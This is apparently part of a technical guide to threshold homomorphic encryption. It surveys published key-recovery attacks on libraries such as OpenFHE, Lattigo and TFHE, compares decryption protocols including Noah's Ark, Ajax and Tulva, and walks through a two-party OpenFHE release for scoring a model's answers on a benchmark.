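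| SEAL, BGV | 4,096 | 227 bits | 661,647 | 52 s |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 16,384 | 256 bits | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |
| OpenFHE, BGV | 16,384 | 256 bits | 3,475,514 | 68 min 50 s |
| Lattigo, BFV | 4,096 | 217 bits | 326,947 | 1 min 25 s |
| Lattigo, BFV with five key holders | 4,096 | 106 bits | 1,137,984 | 18 min 20 s |
| TFHElib, TFHE | 1,024 | 128 bits | 223,098 | 0.4 s |

A high nominal security level does not protect against the attack, because it measures how hard the equations are to solve with the noise in them, and the attack removes the noise.

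The attack failed against HElib because the library keeps a running upper bound on the noise in each ciphertext and blocks decryption when the bound gets too large, so the attacker never sees a wrong answer. Checri and colleagues caution that an attacker might still narrow down the noise and so weaken the encryption.

They also estimated how much making wrong answers negligibly rare would enlarge the modulus and slow multiplication in OpenFHE's BFV. For four successive multiplications, the modulus grows from 240 to 289 bits, and a multiplication takes 33.4 milliseconds instead of 24.6. With five key holders and proper flooding, the modulus grows to 310 bits and multiplication takes 45% longer. The increase is much larger when the larger modulus also requires twice as many coefficients, and in the worst case they measured, multiplication took 4.3 times as long.

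Cheon and colleagues published similar attacks the same year. Their attack on TFHE exploited the small chance that bootstrapping produces a wrong message. The TFHE-rs library allowed about one failure in a trillion, and Concrete-python about one in 131,000. The defence is to make failures rarer. Checri and colleagues found that lowering the failure probability from 2^(−80) to 2^(−128) lengthens a bootstrapping from 40 to 60 milliseconds.

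That defence does not cover every variant. Liu and colleagues attacked relaxed functional bootstrapping, a much faster method that also applies a function to the message. They recovered the key within 10 minutes from every existing version, even when failures were negligibly rare. Their fix changes the step that converts a ciphertext to a smaller modulus and adds essentially no computation.

### Attackers who watch for errors

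An attacker who can alter ciphertexts needs far fewer decryptions. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes an attack in which a malicious server slightly changes stored ciphertexts and sees which ones the client can no longer decrypt correctly. By also timing the computations, the attackers recovered a 630-bit TFHE key with 19,838 queries and a key for FHEW, a related scheme, with 7,565. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) extends this family of attacks to CKKS.

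Flooding does not stop attacks that use altered ciphertexts. In the forum thread *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme*, OpenFHE's team states that its CKKS resists only attacks within the IND-CPA-D definition, so the approval procedure for a joint release has to reject altered ciphertexts.

### Too little noise in a joint decryption

Each key holder in a threshold scheme sees the ciphertext and the result, so each is in the same position as these attackers. Checri and colleagues tested Lattigo's threshold mode with different amounts of flooding noise. Versions up to 4 allowed no such noise, and the attack worked unchanged. In version 5, the noise had a default standard deviation of 3.2 per key holder, and the attack in the table still succeeded.

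In a two-party release, the evaluator receives the owner's partial decryption, a·s₁ plus noise, where a is part of the ciphertext and s₁ is the owner's key share. The evaluator can therefore learn much more from each decryption than an attacker who sees only rounded results. If the owner decrypts the same ciphertext 1,000 times, adding fresh noise with standard deviation 3.2 each time, the average is typically within about 0.1 of a·s₁. The evaluator can then round the average to get a·s₁ exactly and solve for s₁.

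Examples supplied with Lattigo suggest a standard deviation of 2³⁰. This value is fixed, but an attacker can enlarge a ciphertext's noise at will by adding copies of the ciphertext together. Only a ciphertext with no noise still decrypts correctly however many copies the attacker adds, so the attacker can identify the noiseless ones, and each gives an error-free equation for the key. Checri and colleagues identified 13 of them among 600 ciphertexts. They estimate that a full attack would need about 50 times as many ciphertexts as before and consider it entirely practical.

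The flooding noise therefore has to grow with both the ciphertext noise and the security level λ. The introduction to their paper calls the required noise "λ-independent", which contradicts their own analysis.

The implementation of *HE-OFT* still uses small flooding noise, eight times as large as the noise in a fresh encryption. This value comes from its library's tests. Averaging 64 openings of one ciphertext would reduce the flooding noise to the size of the fresh noise. The paper acknowledges that repeated queries can lead to key recovery.

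### The developers' reply

Li and Micciancio's attacker can use any ordinary result, but the 2024 attacks on OpenFHE's flooding and on BFV and BGV work only if the attacker can run a computation that creates more noise than the parameters allow for. Alexandru and colleagues, who include developers of OpenFHE, argue that such attacks misuse the libraries.

A proposed application-aware security model defines an application as a set of circuits and the inputs each may receive, for example all circuits with at most d successive multiplications on numbers no larger than μ. Key generation takes this description as input and chooses parameters to suit it. The security guarantee covers only the circuits and inputs in the description.

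For exact schemes, they prove that ordinary IND-CPA security then implies IND-CPA-D security, provided wrong results are negligibly rare. For CKKS, the flooding noise only has to cover the largest noise in the agreed application, not in every circuit the scheme could run.

On this view, Guo and colleagues declared a sum of different inputs and then ran a sum of copies, which is a different circuit. Alexandru and colleagues also reject the advice to use worst-case estimates as a general fix, because a worst-case bound for one circuit does not apply to another circuit with more additions.

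They are right about the definition, but calling all of this misuse is too generous to the libraries. In the forum thread *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks*, the paper's team conceded that users could not describe their circuits to OpenFHE in enough detail. The setting for the number of additions assumed independent inputs. A user who doubled a ciphertext ten times would naturally have entered 10, but the correct entry was 1,024 because the noise grows by that factor. The team said it would propose changes. The attacks on TFHE libraries also used default parameters, as Alexandru and colleagues acknowledge.

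### Whether rivals can enforce an agreed application

Alexandru and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol, and they make users responsible for staying within the application. They note that no existing design detects every violation, such as invalid ciphertexts or correlated ciphertexts in place of independent ones. An owner and an evaluator can't rely on each other to follow these rules, so they have to check each condition separately.

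The circuit is the easiest to enforce, because the approval procedure already checks it by repeating the computation. If the owner computes with plaintext weights, the proof of correct evaluation must also show that the weights are below the agreed limit.

Input sizes are harder to check, because nobody can tell from a ciphertext how large its message is. They matter in CKKS because larger messages produce more noise. Alexandru and colleagues assign the size check to the party that encrypts, which in an evaluation may be the attacker. Another reason to grade in BFV is that its messages wrap around at a fixed number, so the application doesn't need to limit their size.

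Independence is also difficult to verify. Identical ciphertexts are easy to spot, but a party can disguise a copy by adding a fresh encryption of zero, which leaves most of the original noise in place. Two rivals should therefore assume the worst case when they add ciphertexts. For a sum of 1,000 marks, the worst-case noise is about 32 times the typical noise, which requires only 5 more bits of modulus. If they assumed typical noise instead and one side submitted disguised copies, the flooding would be 5 bits too small, which would lower the statistical security s by 10 bits.

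Even worst-case sums hold only if each fresh ciphertext has noise within the normal range, and a party can violate this condition by encrypting with excessive noise. Preventing this requires a zero-knowledge proof for each input ciphertext, like those that Hwang and colleagues developed.

A strict limit on decryptions also helps. The attacks in the table need hundreds of thousands of them, and two organisations that approve 16 by hand will never get near that number. Flooding is still necessary, because without it a single decryption can reveal the key.

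### A broken proof for Shamir sharing

Colluding key holders can also exploit the structure of the flooding noise. *(In)Security of Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption based on Shamir Secret Sharing* (Cho, Kim and Lee, 2024) breaks one of the two constructions that Boneh and colleagues proposed in 2018, the one that makes all noise a multiple of (n!)² so that the fractions in the Lagrange coefficients cancel.

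For three holders, (3!)² is 36. Suppose holders 1 and 3 decrypt together and holder 3 is dishonest. Holder 1 has coefficient 3/2. After holder 3 subtracts the score and its own noise, it is left with

36·e + (3/2)·36·e₁ = 36·e + 54·e₁

where 36·e is the ciphertext noise and e₁ is holder 1's flooding noise. With e = 1 and e₁ = 5, this is 306. Dividing by 18 gives 2·e + 3·e₁ = 17, and 17 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The term 3·e₁ contributes nothing to that remainder, so 2·e also leaves remainder 2, and e leaves remainder 1. If e₁ had been five million, the result would have been the same.

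With three holders, the attacker learns only the remainder of e modulo 3. This is enough to break the simulation property that Boneh and colleagues claimed, because a simulator without e cannot reproduce the pattern. In larger groups, the attacker can recover all of e and then solve for the key. For a 50-of-100 scheme, a formula that Cho and colleagues extrapolated from experiments but did not prove implies that 49 colluding holders could recover an e of up to about 130 bits with probability at least one half.

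The original security proof omitted a Lagrange coefficient in front of one noise term. Multiplying the ciphertext noise by (n!)⁴ instead of (n!)² repairs the proof, but Cho and colleagues show that this repair fails with current libraries. These libraries add ciphertexts without refreshing them, so an attacker who can choose the circuit can add a ciphertext to itself until the protective factor cancels modulo q. Refreshing after every addition would prevent this but would be much slower. Enforcing an agreed circuit, as described above, would also prevent the repeated addition.

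Cho and colleagues do not attack the other construction of Boneh and colleagues. Its key holders only add their pieces of the key, so there are no Lagrange coefficients to exploit. With three custodians on each side, it is the safer of the two constructions. Additive 2-of-2 sharing has no Lagrange coefficients either.

*On Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Colin de Verdière, Passelègue and Stehlé, 2026) describes further efficient key-recovery attacks on threshold schemes and proposes a defence that masks each partial decryption with a pseudorandom function.

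### Warning signs

Most of these attacks leave traces in the release ledger or in the requests themselves. Key holders should stop and investigate in the following cases:

- A result is wrong or out of range. With correct parameters this should practically never happen, and Alexandru and colleagues advise treating a failed noise check as a critical error. The sides should agree beforehand to retire the key after any unexplained failure. If they report which ciphertexts failed and try again, they give an attacker the information it needs.
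- Someone asks to open a ciphertext from a circuit that is not on the signed list. It is no excuse that the result is already known, or that the ciphertext only contains zero. Checri and colleagues recovered keys almost entirely from encryptions of zero.
- Several requests involve related ciphertexts, such as the same one again, a multiple of it, or its sum with another.
- The program adds a ciphertext to itself many times, or has far more additions than the scoring needs. Both sides should look for this before they sign the program.
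- The software uses a fixed or default amount of flooding noise. Each side should calculate the required amount for the agreed program and compare it with the value in the code.

If one of these signs appears after an opening, the sides should assume that the key may have leaked. A new key protects only the data they encrypt with it. Anyone who kept the old ciphertexts and has recovered the old key can still read them, so the evaluator may also have to replace its questions.

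## Decryption protocols that avoid or limit noise flooding

The modulus in TFHE is often only 64 bits, so flooding noise as large as BFV can tolerate would leave almost no room for the message. Most recent work on threshold decryption therefore concerns TFHE. Some designs enlarge the ciphertext just before decryption, and others remove the noise before anyone sees the result.

Several of these designs are built to decrypt thousands of values per second, a speed that an owner and an evaluator opening a few scores don't need. Their protocol needs to stay secure if one of them cheats, use a key that no dealer has seen, and keep parameters small enough not to slow the evaluation.

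### Noah's Ark: enlarging the ciphertext, then flooding

Noah's Ark, which Dahl and colleagues published in 2023, keeps TFHE's small parameters during the computation and switches to large ones at the end. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Ajax*, describe how it works:

1. The computing party produces the score ciphertext with the usual small modulus.
2. It bootstraps this ciphertext to a much larger modulus, which also reduces the noise.
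3. The key holders compute their partial decryptions and add flooding noise.
4. The recipient combines the partial decryptions and rounds.

In the running example, the score ciphertext has a gap of 64 between messages and noise of 3. Bootstrapping might turn it into one with a gap of 65,536 and the same noise. Decryption then tolerates total noise up to about 32,000, so the flooding noise can be 10,000 times as large as the ciphertext noise. Step 2 uses only public evaluation keys, so either side can repeat it to check the result.

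The extra bootstrapping takes up most of the decryption time. Hu and colleagues cite 242 milliseconds per decryption on a local network and 292 on a wide-area one. Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues (2025) cite 316 milliseconds in *High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption*. All three figures come from the Noah's Ark paper. Zyskind and colleagues found no public implementation that they could time themselves.

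Noah's Ark provides about 40 bits of statistical security and gives correct results as long as fewer than a third of the key holders are malicious. It does not include a protocol for generating the key.

### Rounding without seeing the noise

Zyskind and colleagues avoid noise flooding. The key holders compute the noise as secret shares, so none of them can read it, then subtract it and reveal only the noise-free result.

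In the example, the owner subtracts its partial decryption from b, which gives 285 − 481 = 828 modulo 1024. The evaluator takes the negative of its own partial decryption, −121, which is 903. These are shares of 707, or 64·11 + 3. Opening 707 would reveal the noise, so the two sides do the following instead:

1. One side adds 32, half the gap, to its share so that the noise cannot be negative. The shared total is now 739, which leaves remainder 35 when divided by 64.
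2. The sides have already generated a random mask r between 0 and 63, which they also hold in shares. Say it is 50. They open only the sum of the remainder and the mask, modulo 64. Here that is 35 + 50 = 85, or 21. Since every value of r is equally likely, the 21 reveals nothing about the noise.
3. They work out, still in shares, whether the sum wrapped round. It did if the opened number is smaller than r. As 21 is smaller than 50, the remainder is 21 − 50 + 64 = 35.
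4. They subtract the shared 35 from the shared 739 and open the result, 704, which is 64·11.

The comparison in step 3 is the difficult part, because nobody may learn r. The sides compare the numbers digit by digit, using lookup tables that they prepared in advance. In base 8, the digits of 21 are 2 and 5, and those of 50 are 6 and 2. Each digit of r has a table with an entry for every digit the opened number might have in that position. The entry is −1 if the opened number's digit is smaller than r's, 0 if they are equal and 1 if it is larger. The sides hold all the entries in shares, so they can select one without reading it.

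Here they select the entries for 2 and 5, which are −1 and 1. They double the leading digit's entry and get −2 + 1 = −1. The negative total means 21 is smaller than r. One more table converts this total, again under a mask, into the correction for step 3.

For a 64-bit modulus, Zyskind and colleagues use eight digit tables and one final table per decryption. With four parties and a ping time of 1 millisecond, a decryption took 8.5 milliseconds. This rose to 55.6 milliseconds with a ping time of 10 milliseconds, because the parties exchange five rounds of messages. All the parties ran on one server with a simulated network.

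Building the tables for 1,000 decryptions took 1.35 seconds and 79 megabytes of traffic per party. These figures exclude the random material the parties need to multiply shared numbers, which accounts for nearly all the traffic. Each decryption uses 2,478 such multiplications, and their random material requires about 4.5 megabytes of traffic per party with the most efficient method Zyskind and colleagues cite. Sixteen decryptions would take about 72 megabytes, less than twice the traffic for generating a joint BFV key with its rotation keys.

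### How the rounding protocol catches a cheat

The version that Zyskind and colleagues timed has active security even if all parties but one are malicious. It runs on SPDZ2k, an existing protocol for computing on shared numbers. SPDZ2k attaches an authentication tag to every shared value, equal to the value multiplied by a secret number α. The parties hold both α and the tag in shares.

If the owner adds 64 to its last message to gain an extra correct answer, the tag must grow by 64·α to pass the check, but the owner doesn't know α. Its chance of guessing the right change is about 2^(−64). If the check fails, the evaluator stops before accepting a score. The owner can still prevent a release by dropping out.

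The key shares need tags too, so adding two key parts as in ordinary joint key generation is not enough. Zyskind and colleagues assume that the parties have a secure procedure for generating the key, and they do not measure how long such a procedure takes.

The parties still need the approval procedure, because the protocol decrypts any ciphertext that the honest parties agree to open. Attacks that exploit incorrect decryption results also still apply, because the protocol gives exactly the same answer as ordinary decryption, even when the noise is too large.

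### Ajax: leaving out the comparison

Hu and colleagues open the noise under a random mask in the same way, but skip the comparison. They draw the mask r from a range centred on zero, here −32 to 31. If the noise e is tiny compared with the gap Δ, then e + r almost never leaves this range. The rest is simple algebra:

(Δ·m + e) mod Δ = e

e = (e + r) − r

Δ·m = (Δ·m + e) − e

The sides carry out each line on their shares. They need the mask in two forms, as shares modulo q and as shares modulo Δ. If q is a multiple of Δ, as 1024 is of 64, each side gets the second form by reducing its share of the first. With a mask of 10, the numbers are:

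| Step | Owner | Evaluator | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of Δ·m + e (mod 1024) | 828 | 903 | 707 |
| The same shares mod 64, which give e | 60 | 7 | 3 |
| Shares of the mask r (mod 1024) | 700 | 334 | 10 |
| The same shares mod 64 | 60 | 14 | 10 |
| Masked noise e + r, opened to both (mod 64) | 56 | 21 | 13 |
| Shares of e, from 13 − r (mod 1024) | 337 | 690 | 3 |
| Shares of Δ·m, sent to the recipient (mod 1024) | 491 | 213 | 704 |

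The recipient divides 704 by 64 and gets 11. If the evaluator is the recipient, it learns nothing beyond the score from the owner's last message, 491, because it could compute that number itself by multiplying 11 by 64 and subtracting its own 213. In a flooded decryption, the evaluator also learns the sum of the ciphertext noise and the flooding noise.

The method fails if e + r leaves the range. With a mask of 30, the sum is 33, which wraps to −31. The sides then calculate the noise as −31 − 30 = −61 and subtract that from 707, which gives 768, a score of 12. The chance of failure is |e|/Δ, or 3 in 64 here. Hu and colleagues choose parameters that reduce it to about one in a billion.

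At that error rate, a service that decrypts a thousand values per second would get a wrong result roughly every two weeks. Errors are also more likely when the noise is large, so they reveal something about it and limit the security. Hu and colleagues therefore claim only about 30 bits of statistical security. Sixteen openings reduce this to 26 bits, which still leaves a dishonest side almost no advantage.

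For a key with three holders, two of whom decrypt, Hu and colleagues report decryption times of 0.9 milliseconds per ciphertext on a local network and 5.4 on a wide-area one. These averages over 20,000 ciphertexts include the time for preparing the masks. Decrypting a single score takes longer over a wide-area network, because the two rounds of messages alone take at least 100 milliseconds when a round trip takes 100. Hu and colleagues calculate that Ajax is 5.7 to 283.6 times as fast as Noah's Ark, but acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because Noah's Ark withstands malicious holders.

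The timed version of Ajax has only passive security, so it would not detect an owner that raises its own score. Hu and colleagues outline an extension to active security and advise against using their current code in real systems. Ajax's main benefit is its small parameters. It uses a 53-bit modulus, while Hu and colleagues give 80 to 128 bits for plain flooding with TFHE.

### Why two parties cannot have an honest majority

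Ajax also includes key generation, which took 17.6 seconds for three parties on a local network and 218.6 seconds on a wide-area one. For 21 parties, it took 91.9 seconds on the local network and 908 seconds on the wide-area one. Nearly all the traffic comes from generating the bootstrapping key. Key generation assumes an honest majority, meaning more than half of the parties do not try to learn the others' secrets.

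Ajax's key generation tolerates at most (n − 1)/2 curious parties out of n, rounded down. For two parties, such as an owner and an evaluator, that limit is zero. The Shamir polynomial then has degree zero, so it is a constant, and each party's "share" is the whole key. The protocol must therefore assume that neither party is curious about the other's secrets, in which case they could use an ordinary key.

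Adding servers on each side does not help. If each side runs two, the protocol tolerates one curious server out of four, but each side controls two. A neutral third party would satisfy the assumption if it stayed neutral, but as in any 2-of-3 scheme, both sides would lose their veto. Noah's Ark needs an even larger share of honest parties, and at least four independent parties to tolerate one malicious party.

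The honest majority lets Ajax generate keys with less noise. When parties generate a key by adding their parts, each publishes its part separately, so each part needs the full amount of noise. In Ajax the parties share their noise by Shamir's method and reveal only the total, so only the honest parties' combined noise has to reach the full amount. With three parties, at least two of them honest, each can use half the usual variance. The total is then 1.5 times the variance of an ordinary key, compared with three times when the parties add separate parts. With two parties, one of which may be dishonest, Ajax's technique would not reduce the noise, because the honest party has to supply the full amount alone and the total is twice the ordinary variance with either method.

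Ajax decrypts with additive shares and stays secure even if all but one of the parties are curious, so it does not need an honest majority. The two sides could therefore generate a BFV key by adding their parts and use Ajax only to decrypt. Hu and colleagues say their method extends to BFV, BGV and CKKS, although they implemented it only for TFHE-like schemes.

A BFV ciphertext with 16,384 coefficients would need a separate mask for each coefficient, which would take about a minute and a half at 5.4 milliseconds per mask. The parties can avoid most of this work if the program leaves the same total in every slot. The message polynomial is then a constant, so they need to open only one coefficient.

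### Tulva: holders who are never online together

The rounding protocol and Ajax are interactive, so all participating holders must be online at the same time. In a synchronous scheme, the holders must at least know in advance who will take part. In an asynchronous scheme, each holder can compute its partial decryption at any time, without knowing who else will contribute, and anyone can combine the first t that arrive.

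Cini, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Tulva*, add asynchronous decryption to an existing FHE scheme by giving it a second key, which is used only for decryption:

1. A trusted dealer generates the FHE key and the decryption key. It divides the decryption key among the holders by Shamir's method and publishes an encryption of the FHE key under it.
2. After the computation, someone bootstraps the score ciphertext to a larger modulus and uses the published encryption to switch it to the decryption key. This needs no key shares.
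3. Each holder computes a partial decryption with its share, adds flooding noise and sends the result.
4. Anyone who has t partial decryptions combines them and rounds.

The published encryption works like a relinearization key, except that it contains the FHE key itself instead of its square. To limit how much the Lagrange coefficients amplify the flooding noise, Cini and colleagues place the Shamir shares at roots of unity in the polynomial ring instead of at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The coefficients then stay fairly small, especially if t is small or close to the number of holders.

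On a server with 128 virtual processors, step 2 took 0.5 seconds for a 16-of-512 scheme, a partial decryption took 3.7 milliseconds, and the combination took 0.5 milliseconds. With the smallest parameters tested, step 2 took 0.13 seconds and a partial decryption took 0.64 milliseconds.

Flooding still requires a large modulus at decryption (368 bits in the 16-of-512 case), although the FHE computation keeps its usual small parameters. The modulus is large partly because Cini and colleagues allow for 2⁶⁴ decryptions. The flooding noise grows with the square root of that number, as in the formula of Li and colleagues, so a limit of 16 decryptions would save about 30 bits.

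Tulva also covers releases that the holders never finish. Every ciphertext carries a random tag that affects the switch in step 2. If decryption requires two holders and only the owner sends its partial decryption, an outsider who intercepts it learns nothing about the score. The evaluator can still learn the score by completing the decryption with its own share.

Tulva is unsuitable for two rivals because it needs a trusted dealer to generate the keys, and Cini and colleagues leave key generation without a dealer to future work. Tulva also doesn't support ordinary CKKS directly, because CKKS has no gap between the message and the noise.

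*Threshold FHE with Efficient Asynchronous Decryption* (Brakerski, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also lets holders answer at different times, and it tolerates malicious holders. Holders must prove in zero knowledge that their messages are correct, and they can prepare these proofs in batches before anyone knows the inputs or the program. The scheme still uses flooding. The size of the modulus grows by about 3N/4 + t for N holders, which is very little for two holders.

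Asynchronous decryption lets two organisations each keep their key share on a machine that is never connected to a network and carry the partial decryption out on a memory stick. An ordinary 2-of-2 scheme with flooding already allows this. The participants are always the same, so each side can respond in its own time.

### Which protocol suits two rivals

For decrypting a few scores in BFV, ordinary noise flooding with additive shares is still the simplest choice. It needs only one message from each side and a somewhat larger modulus, with no dealer. However, neither side can tell whether the other's partial decryption is correct.

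If cheating is a serious risk, the rounding protocol of Zyskind and colleagues is the best of the newer designs, because it detects a cheat even when there are only two parties. It assumes authenticated key generation, which someone still has to build. Ajax suits two parties that compute in TFHE and trust each other to follow the protocol, provided they find another way to generate the key. They could also borrow the enlarging step from Noah's Ark and then flood with additive shares, since that step is a form of bootstrapping that doesn't depend on how many parties are honest.

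| | Noah's Ark | Zyskind and colleagues | Ajax (Hu and colleagues) | Tulva (Cini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the noise | Bootstrap to a larger modulus, then flood | Remove it by joint rounding | Open it under a mask, then subtract | Switch to a separate key, then flood |
| Protection during decryption | Active, if less than a third are malicious | Active, even if all but one are malicious | Passive, even if all but one are curious | Secrecy against any t − 1 colluding holders, but no check on partial decryptions |
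| Key generation | Not included | Assumed, not timed | 17.6 s or 218.6 s for three parties, with an honest majority | Trusted dealer |
| Decryption time | 242 to 316 ms | 8.5 ms for four parties at 1 ms ping, plus preparation | 0.9 or 5.4 ms, averaged over 20,000 ciphertexts | 0.5 s public step, then 3.7 ms per holder, for 16-of-512 |
| Holders online together | For the preparation, in larger groups | Yes | Yes | No |
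| Use for an owner and an evaluator | Only the enlarging step | Best protection against cheating, once key generation exists | For TFHE, with a different key generation | None without a dealer both trust |

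## A two-party release in OpenFHE, step by step

OpenFHE is a C++ library with a Python wrapper. One of its sample programs, *threshold-fhe.py*, goes through joint key generation, a small computation and joint decryption. It makes the calls in the right order, but a single process runs all the parties and holds every secret key. In a real release, the owner and the evaluator have to make their calls on separate machines.

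The example is a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with encrypted grading. An enclave has run the model and encrypts the model's choices under the joint public key, with one slot per option. The evaluator encrypts its answer key in the same form. The owner should not encrypt the choices itself, because it could put a 1 in all four slots of every question and score 1,000.

### Agreeing on the settings

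Both sides need the same crypto context, the object that holds the parameters. For BFV, they start from `CCParamsBFVRNS` and set:

| Call | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `SetPlaintextModulus` | 65537 | The total, at most 1,000, must not wrap round |
| `SetMultiplicativeDepth` | 2 | One multiplication to compare the answers, one to mask the unused slots |
| `SetBatchSize` | 4096 | 4,000 slots, rounded up to a power of two |
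| `SetEvalAddCount` | 4096 | The worst case for adding up the slots in 12 doublings |
| `SetThresholdNumOfParties` | 2 | The number of key holders |
| `SetMultipartyMode` | `NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY` | Larger noise in each partial decryption |

OpenFHE recommends that users choose a security level and let the library select the remaining parameters. According to *Package {openfhe.R}*, the manual of the library's R interface, decryption fails if the depth is too small, and every operation slows down if it is too large.

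The library uses the number of parties only to determine how large the joint secret key can get, though the setting is easy to mistake for a threshold. In the forum thread *OpenFHE-Python*, a user of the five-party example changed it from 5 to 3, combined only three partial decryptions and got meaningless numbers, because all five shares were still necessary.

`GenCryptoContext` then creates the context, and the sides enable five groups of functions in it: `PKE`, `KEYSWITCH`, `LEVELEDSHE`, `ADVANCEDSHE` and `MULTIPARTY`.

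### Generating the keys in three rounds

The owner goes first. Everything in the third column can be public.

| Round and side | Calls | Sends | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, owner | `KeyGen` | Its public key | Its key share |
| 1, owner | `KeySwitchGen`, `EvalSumKeyGen` | First parts of the multiplication and summation keys | |
| 2, evaluator | `MultipartyKeyGen` on the owner's public key | The joint public key | Its key share |
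| 2, evaluator | `MultiKeySwitchGen`, `MultiAddEvalKeys`, `MultiMultEvalKey` | The combined multiplication key and its own share of the final one | |
| 2, evaluator | `MultiEvalSumKeyGen`, `MultiAddEvalSumKeys` | The finished summation keys | |
| 3, owner | `MultiMultEvalKey` | Its share of the final multiplication key | |

Anyone can now add the two final shares with `MultiAddEvalMultKeys`. The sum is the relinearization key, as *About key combination in Threshold FHE* explains. The computing party loads this key with `InsertEvalMultKey` and loads the summation keys with `InsertEvalSumKey`.

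The evaluator's call returns a key pair containing the joint public key but only the evaluator's share of the corresponding secret key.

`MultipartyKeyGen` also has a second form that takes a list of secret keys, adds them up and returns the complete secret key, as shown in OpenFHE's *Program Listing for File base-multiparty.cpp*. This is useful for tests on one machine, but in a release it would give whoever runs it sole control.

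The order of the rounds also means that the evaluator contributes last to the joint public key, which makes the rogue-key attack possible. In *Threshold encryption with different sources*, a user raised the related worry that the last party alone computes the joint key and could send the others a different one.

The C++ code has the functions needed for a safer order of key generation. With the `fresh` option on, `MultipartyKeyGen` returns only the caller's own part of the public key, and `MultiAddPubKeys` adds two parts together. The sides could put an agreed random polynomial *a* into a dummy public key, each call `MultipartyKeyGen` on it with `fresh` on, exchange hashes of their parts, and only then reveal the parts. This procedure is inferred from the source code and isn't in the sample program, so the sides would have to test it themselves. It also doesn't change how the evaluation keys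 are generated, so their random polynomials would still come from the owner's calls.

### Scoring, and what EvalSum leaves behind

The enclave and the evaluator encode their lists with `MakePackedPlaintext` and encrypt them with `Encrypt` and the joint public key. They send only the ciphertexts. The computing party, which needs no key share, then runs three lines:

```
marks = cc.EvalMult(choices, answers)
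total = cc.EvalSum(marks, 4096)
score = cc.EvalMult(total, mask)
```

The last line clears every slot except the first. The sample program lacks this step, so its output leaks in the same way as the earlier eight-slot example. The program sums the list 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. The output that the user posted in *OpenFHE-Python* is 56, 54, 52, 49, 45, 40, 34, 27, 19, 10. The first number is the correct total, but the differences between neighbouring numbers, together with the final 10, reveal the whole encrypted list.

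Key generation can produce wrong summation keys without reporting an error. In *Lower precision in multiparty architecture?*, a user with three parties found that decryption failed whenever the program called `EvalSum`. The developers declined to check the code, but a likely cause is that it builds the last set of summation keys from only the first and third parties' parts, so the keys don't match the joint key. The code should have added the third party's part to the combined keys of the first two.

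### Two partial decryptions and a sum

Once both sides have approved the score ciphertext, the owner runs the first line below and sends the result to the evaluator. The evaluator runs the other two:

```
p1 = cc.MultipartyDecryptLead([score], owner_share)[0]
p2 = cc.MultipartyDecryptMain([score], evaluator_share)[0]
result = cc.MultipartyDecryptFusion([p1, p2])
```

The key shares never leave their machines. If only the evaluator is to read the score, `p2` stays local too.

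The two decryption calls differ in one term. Each multiplies half of the ciphertext by a key share and adds noise, but the lead call also includes the other half, b. In the toy example, with noise of 7 and −9, the owner's lead call gives 285 − 481 + 7, or 835 modulo 1024. The evaluator's call gives −121 − 9, or 894. They add up to 705, and 705/64 rounds to 11. (OpenFHE stores ciphertexts with the opposite sign, so its code adds where this calculation subtracts.)

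Either party can act as lead, but exactly one must, because b is counted twice if both do and left out if neither does. The fusion code for BFV, in OpenFHE's *Program Listing for File bfvrns-multiparty.cpp*, adds whatever it receives and rounds the sum. It does not check that there is exactly one lead, that every key holder has contributed, or that the contributions are honest. The CKKS version, in OpenFHE's *Program Listing for File ckksrns-multiparty.cpp*, is also a plain sum. Both therefore have only passive security.

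The sample program calls `SetLength` on the result before printing it. This only shortens the list after decryption, so it cannot replace the mask.

### The noise mode for BFV and BGV

OpenFHE uses `FIXED_NOISE_MULTIPARTY` by default. In *Security Guarantees and Best Practices for FIXED_NOISE_MULTIPARTY vs. NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY*, a developer explains that the noise is random and only its standard deviation is fixed, at 2²⁰. The developer says this mode gives some security for a small number of decryptions, "like in the hundreds", but is not secure in general, and recommends `NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY` for strong guarantees.

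The default can be risky even for sixteen uses of a key, which is well below hundreds. If the score ciphertext has 50 bits of noise after its two multiplications, the owner's flooding noise is about a billion times smaller than the noise it has to hide, and the evaluator learns roughly the top 30 bits of each noise value. That doesn't automatically give the evaluator the key, because the noise after a multiplication depends on the key in a complicated way. But changing one setting removes the risk, so two rivals have little reason to accept it.

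OpenFHE splits the ciphertext modulus into a product of smaller moduli, each of which fits into a machine word. In the alternative mode, the code in OpenFHE's *Program Listing for File rns-multiparty.cpp* draws noise uniformly from a range as large as the product of all these moduli except the first. With three 60-bit moduli, the range is 120 bits wide and the gap between BFV messages is about 164 bits, so rounding still removes the noise easily.

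The protection then has a comfortable margin. With 16,384 coefficients and 50 bits of ciphertext noise, the statistical distance is at most 2¹⁴ · 2⁵⁰/2¹²⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁶ for one release and 2⁻⁵² for sixteen.

The mode stops with an error if there are fewer than three moduli, so the program must not shrink the ciphertext too far before decryption. For BFV, the library has no setting for the number of releases or the statistical security, so the parties have to make this calculation themselves, using the worst-case noise of their program.

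### What changes for CKKS

CKKS uses the same key generation and decryption calls. The parties start from `CCParamsCKKSRNS` and encode their data with `MakeCKKSPackedPlaintext`, and the recipient rounds the decrypted total.

OpenFHE lists `SetMultipartyMode` as unavailable for CKKS, which uses the fixed noise internally. The CKKS part of the sample program sets no noise mode, so it decrypts with noise of standard deviation 2²⁰ and is unsuitable for copying into a release unchanged.

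A developer gives the proper procedure in *Support for NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY in threshold CKKS?*. The sides run the program twice:

| | Estimation run | Release run |
|---|---|---|
| `SetDecryptionNoiseMode` | `NOISE_FLOODING_DECRYPT` | `NOISE_FLOODING_DECRYPT` |
| `SetExecutionMode` | `EXEC_NOISE_ESTIMATION` | `EXEC_EVALUATION` |
| Data | Made-up values at the agreed limits | Encrypted answers and choices |
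| Keys | Temporary | The joint key |
| Noise estimate | Read with `GetLogError` | Entered with `SetNoiseEstimate` |

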